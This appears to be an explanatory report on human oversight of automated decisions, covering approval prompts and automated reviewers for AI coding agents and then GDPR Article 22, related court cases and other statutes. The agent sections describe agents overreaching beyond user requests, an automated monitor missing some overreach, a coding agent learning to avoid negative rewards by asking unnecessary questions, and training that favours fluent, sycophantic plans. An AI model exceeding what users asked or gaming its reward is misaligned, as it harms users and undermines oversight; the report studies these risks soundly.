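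Many systems also use lists to decide in advance how to handle certain actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-step gate that blocks anything on a deny list, lets through anything on an allow list, and asks a person about the rest. Designers sort actions onto these lists by how easily each can be undone and how much damage it could do.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for running scientific computations in which an agent can read logs and documents freely and edit files in the user's project folders. The agent must ask before it submits a computing job or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. The last rule is there because a write outside the project could change the agent's own permissions.

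A good approval prompt gives the person the information needed to judge the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, a signal of how reversible it is, the agent's reasons, and a way to modify the action as well as approve or reject it. If nobody answers, the agent should pause rather than treat the lack of an answer as approval.

Many real prompts fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

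An agent can also stop to ask what the user wants, which is different from asking permission. As with deferral, the interruption is worthwhile if fixing a wrong guess would take more effort than answering the question. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

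### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The users' 97% approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would also approve 97% of them if only 3% deserved a refusal. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to judge. Plans may also give them more to disagree with.

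A test of whether reviewers are paying attention has to include a request they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it changed the text of an approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

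Fatigue could explain the decline within sessions, but not the low starting point, since most testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers might do better on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Independent surveys have found similar results, though they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

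In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported doing so more often for six of the seven types of action. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

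*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people need fewer prompts, with 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions an automated reviewer had escalated. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

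People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%. People who set rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

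Yan's experiment does not show why this group was more permissive, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. The session was also too short to produce the fatigue of a working week. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that showing people fewer prompts is enough to make them read the remaining ones. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

The people who judged every action in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions of everyday actions, such as buying a lounge pass, whereas the testers had to spot a dangerous command among routine ones. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the complaint that technical prompts are hard to judge.

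### Automated checks in place of prompts

Many users were already avoiding the prompts. Resilient Cyber, summarising an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

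Agent developers have tried several ways to reduce the interruptions. One is a better sandbox, where the agent can act without asking permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts from this approach. Another is to have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. The most far-reaching change is to have a second AI model review the agent's actions in the user's place.

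Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A classifier checks everything else. It first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the human.

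Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In these misses, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reads every prompt, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

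Few people read that carefully, judging by the later study with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and they stopped six that it allowed. The blogger Willison agreed that this was better than asking people constantly, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

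Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

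OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Most actions run inside the sandbox, and the automated reviewer approves around 99% of the few that reach it. That is higher than the 97% rate for Claude Code's human users, another reason not to judge a reviewer by approval rate alone. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving them.

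These systems may be safer than tired users, but they change what a company can truthfully claim. A developer in auto mode is not in the loop for a command that the classifier allows, because the command runs without any contribution from them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

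### When a click becomes training data

When a person accepts or rejects an AI system's suggestion, they also label it, and the label can be used to train the system. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions people accept and releases new versions throughout the day. Tab suggests a developer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor's Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The new model showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, according to ZenML's summary of the project.

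Cursor later extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer, turning users' interactions with the live agent into rewards. It can produce an updated model every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by asking unnecessary questions instead of making edits. Developers do want the agent to ask questions when instructions are unclear.

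Cursor's examples concern suggestions and edits, but permission decisions can be reused too. Michael and Roesner describe research systems that turn a user's approval into a rule for later requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Refusals can also be reused. Anthropic built its set of 52 overreaching actions partly from cases in which employees had said no, then used it to test the classifier that now replaces most prompts. If people stop refusing dangerous actions, developers will have fewer examples to test with.

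Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident, simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. They present this as a risk and don't measure it in a deployed agent, but sycophancy arises in the same way.

The lender could likewise train its model on its officers' decisions. Each click would then put a human in the loop in both senses, by deciding an application, as a lawyer would expect, and supplying a training label, as an engineer would. The queue would yield 18,000 labels a year, but each would record what an officer did in about five minutes, which may not be what a careful officer would have done. If officers mostly followed the model's score, retraining would make the model more confident in the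 predictions it already makes. Fewer applications would then fall between the two thresholds, so officers would check less of the model's output. The audit would be a better source of labels because it also covers cases in which the model was confident, but it supplies only about 1,000 a year.

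## GDPR Article 22 and the human who takes the decision

Each month, the lender's system refuses 3,500 of the 10,000 applications it receives before anyone opens the file. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions of this kind. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

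Article 22 explains much of what European lawyers mean by "human in the loop", though it does not mention a loop. It concerns whether a human took part in a single decision about a single person. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data, such as the lender in a loan application.

### What the article covers

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is serious enough.

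The effect is usually the easiest to settle. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a social benefit. For "similarly significant" effects, lawyers turn to the *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), known as WP251. The EU's data protection regulators wrote the guidelines jointly, and the European Data Protection Board, which now coordinates those regulators, has endorsed them. The guidelines' examples are decisions that affect access to credit, health care, a job or a university place. Most targeted advertising does not qualify, although the regulators thought that repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in known financial difficulty might.

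The text of Article 22 does not limit it to unfavourable decisions. Each of the lender's 5,000 automatic approvals leads to a contract, so these decisions probably have legal effects too, although applicants who are approved rarely complain.

Although Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, the guidelines treat it as a prohibition that applies whether or not an applicant objects. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. The lender therefore has to justify all 3,500 refusals, including those of applicants who have never heard of Article 22.

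### When full automation is allowed

A controller may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, and the argument would be about the word "necessary". Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the controller has an effective alternative that intrudes less on people's privacy. The regulators accept that the volume of work can make routine human involvement impractical. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. The lender could point to its own 10,000 applications and to customers who expect an answer within minutes. A regulator could reply that a ten-minute review of every automatic refusal would be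 expensive but possible, since it would take roughly four more full-time staff.

Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it has to be freely given and an applicant who must either accept an automated decision or go without a loan has little real choice. The lender's reliance on consent would be easier to defend if applicants could choose to have an officer decide instead, without being worse off.

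When a controller relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 of the article requires safeguards that let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must lay down its own suitable safeguards. Under paragraph 4, the controller can use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law serving a substantial public interest.

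### Before the refusal or after it

A human can therefore matter to Article 22 at two points, with different legal results.

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The lender | The applicant |
| Cases reviewed | Every case the lender wants to keep outside Article 22 | Only those whose applicants ask |
| Legal result | The decision is not solely automated | The decision is still solely automated, but the applicant has a safeguard |
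| If the review is a formality | The decision counts as solely automated after all | The lender breaches paragraph 3 |

In Baum and Laux's scheme, the officer who signs refusals is "in the loop", and the reviewer who reopens them on request is "on the loop". The reviewer is an awkward fit, though, because the review can still change that applicant's result after the refusal has taken effect.

The two arrangements can use the same staff time very differently. The lender could spend 58 hours a month giving each of the 3,500 automatic refusals a one-minute check. If it instead reviewed refusals only on request, and 5% of refused applicants asked, the same 58 hours would allow 20 minutes for each of the 175 requests. The longer review is much more likely to find a mistake, but the other 3,325 applicants get no review.

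Some of those applicants will have accepted the result, and others will not know they can ask for human intervention. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A safeguard that people must request will tend to miss those who know little about their rights, who may also be the least able to find a loan elsewhere.

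A lender needs one of Article 22's three exceptions before it lets a system refuse an applicant without human involvement. Otherwise, the refusal is unlawful, even if an officer reviews and reverses it the next morning.

### What counts as a human decision

Under the guidelines, a decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. A controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee press a button to release each batch of refusals. A very literal reading of "solely" would exempt those refusals because a human took part in all of them, which would make the article easy to avoid.

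Human review counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The GDPR requires a written analysis, called a data protection impact assessment, for high-risk uses of personal data. The controller should use this assessment to record how far people are involved in the decision-making and at what stage.

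The officer with one minute per refusal might pass part of this test. If company policy allows officers to overturn any refusal and all of them are trained underwriters, they have authority and competence. But nobody can read an applicant's bank statements, employment record and credit history in a minute, so they could not consider all the relevant data. Neither could an officer who had ten minutes but saw only the score. An officer who had the whole file but needed a manager's permission to disagree with the model would lack authority.

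An officer can use the model's recommendation and still take the decision. The guidelines give an example in which an automated process produces what amounts to a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding. The regulators would not call that decision solely automated. The guidelines don't specify how many other factors the person must consider or how often the decision should differ from the recommendation.

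In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the draft requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The second requirement is harder to prove, because a lender can show authority with a job description but needs a record of cases in which its officers overruled the algorithm to show that they use it.

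For reviews after the decision, the guidelines add that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has supplied. One advantage of a later review is that an applicant may be able to explain, for example, that a missed payment was a bank's mistake, which an officer looking only at the original file could not have known.

The contractors who ranked a model's answers during training could not meet this test, but a later section considers whether their work can count in some other way.

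Review queues cause another difficulty because people examine only some of the cases. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, discuss systems in which human input looks adequate overall but some people get a fully automated result. The lender's officers may take great care over the 1,500 applications they decide each month, but that doesn't help the 3,500 people whom the system refused automatically, because Article 22 applies to the decision about each person, not to the lender's average. Binns and Veale also point out that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human is involved, so looking only at the last step can be misleading.

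### When the credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice dealt with an early automated step in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, decided 7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay and sells the resulting score to banks and other businesses.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers took the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which declined to act, so she went to the administrative court in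 Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

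The Court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to meet the requirements of Article 22 or give the fuller explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank could not give OQ that explanation either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A loan officer may have signed the refusal of OQ's application, but the Court did not need to rule that out because it considered how much the result depended on the score. If officers almost always follow a score, the score can be the decision in law even though a person completes the last step.

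Lawyers have criticised the judgment for leaving "strongly" undefined. The authentic German version uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" but doesn't supply a measurable test either. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive on their own. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores comes close to what the Wiesbaden court described, but one that treats the score as one factor among ten and refuses 60% of them probably does not. It is hard to say how a court would rule on a bank that refuses 85% after an officer has checked each applicant's income.

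A high refusal rate is also weak evidence by itself, like the high approval rates for AI agents' requests, because careful officers will usually agree with an accurate score. Files that contain good evidence against the score would be more informative. If officers follow the score in those cases too, the score is probably determining the decision.

The ruling also assigns some duties awkwardly. If SCHUFA makes the automated decision, it is the controller that has to offer human intervention, but its staff can only correct a score, not grant a loan. SCHUFA also needs an exception to Article 22's ban on such decisions. It had no loan contract with OQ, and the Court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

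In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her creditworthiness inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The explanation makes a later human review useful, because people can hardly contest a decision or correct an error if they don't know what the decision was based on.

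### What Uber's and Ola's reviewers did

In SCHUFA, the Court looked at how much depended on the score, while the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the human reviewers in cases it decided on 4 April 2023. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to find out how the companies' software had made decisions about them, and some challenged the loss of their accounts.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation in 2021. The process Uber described involves more human review than most lenders would give a refused application.

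The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. The closures therefore counted as solely automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to information about the reasoning behind them.

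The two courts ruled differently largely because they differed in what they were willing to infer from a procedure. Two employees' signatures are good evidence of a human decision if each employee examined the driver's trips and could have reached a different conclusion, but the second signature adds very little if both simply confirmed the software's warning. Uber wanted to rely on the human involvement, so it had to show what its employees had done, not just describe the procedure.

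In the Ola case, the district court found in 2021 that the company deducted money from drivers' earnings without human intervention. The appeal court later ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions. Like SCHUFA's credit scores, fraud scores are calculated early in a process and can influence what work or money a person then receives.

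These cases concerned particular drivers and the companies' evidence, so they do not set a fixed standard for every review team. They do suggest that if the lender wants to prove that its officers take decisions, it should keep evidence such as records of the officers' training, the information on their screens, the time they spent on each file, and their reasons for disagreeing with the model.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

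The AP later examined another set of Uber's deactivations and imposed one of the largest fines in the GDPR's history. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, represented by a French human rights organisation. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the case to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

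Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP also found that the software permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

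CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding mainly to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which breached Article 13's separate duty to inform people.

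The AP counted temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court had taken a narrower view, finding one automatic block too short to have a significant effect. The difference matters to engineers, who often design a system to suspend an account first and queue the case for human review. They see the suspension as a precaution before the decision, but for a driver who has no income that week, it may already be the decision, and a later review does not mean that a human was involved in it.

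Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud.

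The AP dated its decision 17 August 2026 and published it four days later. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. The European Data Protection Board reported in October that Uber had appealed and that no court had made a final decision. Large GDPR fines often shrink or disappear on appeal. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 in which close to 40% of the total value of announced fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

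The appeal court found that Uber had a review team but could not show that its work was more than symbolic, whereas the AP's fine was based on a finding that no human was involved in the process at all. The AP's finding is easier to defend if its facts are right, because nobody needs to decide how much review would have been enough. For the same reason, it gives less guidance on when a weak review stops being meaningful.

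### Credit and recruitment

Regulators have also used Article 22 against smaller companies. Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that certain automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under the article, according to PPC Land. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated a person's score. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

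Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for failing to explain automated decisions adequately. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, who then asked for an explanation. The fine was not for the automation itself. A lender can have a valid exception for automation and still break the law by handling applicants' questions badly.

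The European Data Protection Board plans a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Hiring often combines human and automated decisions, much like the lender's queue. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50. The recruiter may decide who gets the job, but the other 950 are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The GDPR's recitals mention online recruitment without human intervention alongside credit, and the guidelines accept that automated sifting may sometimes be necessary. An employer relying on that exception would still have to offer human review to rejected applicants who asked for it.

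### The proposed rewrite

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which a controller may make one. The exceptions stayed broadly the same, but under the one for contracts, automation could now be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

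That addition counters the regulator's argument about four more full-time staff. At present, the lender's claim that automation is necessary is weaker because officers could review the refusals. Under the Commission's version, that possibility would not prevent the lender from automating. The proposal kept the right to obtain human intervention after a decision, so it would mainly make it easier to leave a human out beforehand.

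Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, initially seemed unwilling to make the change. On 20 February they received a revised draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May version restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

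By 22 June, the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again included an amendment to Article 22. It appears to keep the wording of an individual right while accepting the Commission's main point about contracts. Under recital 38, a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This comparison covers only automated methods, so it would not require the lender to consider using an officer.

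PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different if the Commission's text had been in force. Uber could have argued more easily that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to persuade the regulator of this and give drivers a real opportunity to have a person reconsider the deactivations. The change would not have affected the separate finding that Uber told drivers too little.

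The member states announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in a Council of the EU press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect. If the June wording becomes law, the lender will find it easier to defend its 3,500 automatic refusals, but any refused applicant who asks will still be entitled to a reviewer with the authority to approve the loan.

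## Other statutes that say what the human must do

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify what a person must do for a decision to count as human, so regulators and courts have had to work it out. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK and some American states have since written more explicit rules. The strictest rules require a person to make certain decisions, however good the software is. Others let a company automate decisions but impose extra duties, which the company can avoid by properly involving a person.

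### Suspending a platform worker

About 43 million people in the EU find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and sometimes closes accounts. Under Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful to the worker, "shall be taken by a human being".

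This rule has none of Article 22's exceptions, so a platform cannot rely on a driver's consent or argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the driver. The directive's recitals rule out consent as a basis for any processing of platform workers' data, because people who depend on a platform often have no real choice. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

It also rules out suspending an account automatically and then queueing it for human review, because no human made the decision to suspend. The length of the block doesn't matter, although it was in dispute in the Uber cases under Article 22. A restriction is any limit on someone's ability to work through their account, including their access to assignments.

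A platform can still use software to flag the account, as long as a person decides what to do about it. Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so a driver who is defrauding customers can keep working until someone is available to decide. A platform that wants to act overnight needs staff on duty then.

But software sometimes suspends workers by mistake. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and comes from outside the EU, but it suggests that mistaken deactivations are not rare.

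The directive is less clear about what "taking" a decision involves. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effects. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, which includes overriding automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Article 22 has no such protection for reviewers, although an employee who fears for their job may be reluctant to overrule the company's software.

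However, Article 10(2) sets requirements for the staff who oversee the systems and doesn't expressly extend them to whoever decides to suspend a driver. A platform could argue that an untrained employee who clicks "confirm" has made the decision. A court would probably resist that argument, since the directive builds on the GDPR and European regulators already disregard token human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The drafters could have avoided the doubt by repeating the three requirements in Article 10(5).

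Workers also have rights after the decision. The platform must give written reasons by the time a suspension takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss them. A worker who asks for a review must get a written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These rights don't apply to workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU law, which has its own review rules.

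In Baum and Laux's terms, the directive therefore puts someone in the loop for each suspension. It puts others on the loop, because the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated systems with workers' representatives at least every two years, and must change or stop using a system if necessary to prevent further violations.

Few workers can use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. A directive normally creates duties for private companies only through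 national law, so a driver in one of those countries still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Denying medical care in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether to cover the care that a patient's doctor has requested. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

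The law firm Proskauer (2024) notes that the ban applies even if medical necessity is only part of the reason for a denial. Insurers may still use software to support the review, but the software may not rely "solely on a group dataset". So an insurer could not defend the software's conclusion by showing that most patients with the same diagnosis recover without the treatment.

California law before SB 1120 already described utilization review as a process in which licensed professionals approve, modify, delay or deny requests, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. SB 1120 mainly added an explicit statement that software may not replace those professionals.

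Under the act, an insurer could still use a review queue in which its system approves the clearest requests immediately and sends the rest to a physician, much as the lender's system does with loans. The ban covers denials, delays and modifications but doesn't mention approvals, so automatic approval looks fairly safe. An opponent could argue that an approval is also a determination of medical necessity, which the act reserves for professionals.

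The word "delay" is harder to interpret. A patient whose request the software sends to the queue waits longer than one whose request goes straight through. If every such wait counted as a delay by the software, insurers could hardly use queues at all, so a court may well reject that reading. A system that put the most expensive requests at the back of the queue would be harder to defend.

A law that requires a professional licence has a practical advantage, because anyone can check whether a reviewer has one. Checking whether the reviewer considered the patient's history is much harder. A regulator would need evidence about individual reviews to prove that a licensed physician signed denials without opening the files.

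### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". European regulators had already used "meaningful" in guidelines, but the UK has put it in the statute. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

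For now, the most detailed account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making that the regulator updated on 31 March, lists five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
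- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The training criterion is more demanding than the EU guidelines' requirement of competence to change the decision. An experienced loan officer who is good at judging applicants but doesn't know which kinds of applicant the model tends to misjudge could meet the EU standard but not the ICO's.

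The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The lender's monthly audit covers 85 of 8,500 automatic decisions, which leaves 8,415 with no human involvement. The audit doesn't stop the other 85 from being solely automated either, because the ICO says a human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. The audit may still be a good way to find faults in the model.

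The guidance gives an example of software that supports a human decision. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO regards the manager's role as meaningful involvement. In a contrasting example, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on their predicted productivity, and nobody reviews the result.

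Some automatic results are not decisions by the system, because a person has already decided. For example, a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, and the till only applies that choice. The lender could say the same about a fixed rule that rejects applicants under 18, but not about a model that estimates whether someone will repay, because the model evaluates the applicant. The ICO also rules out relying on the people who designed or built the system, which matters later for training-stage oversight.

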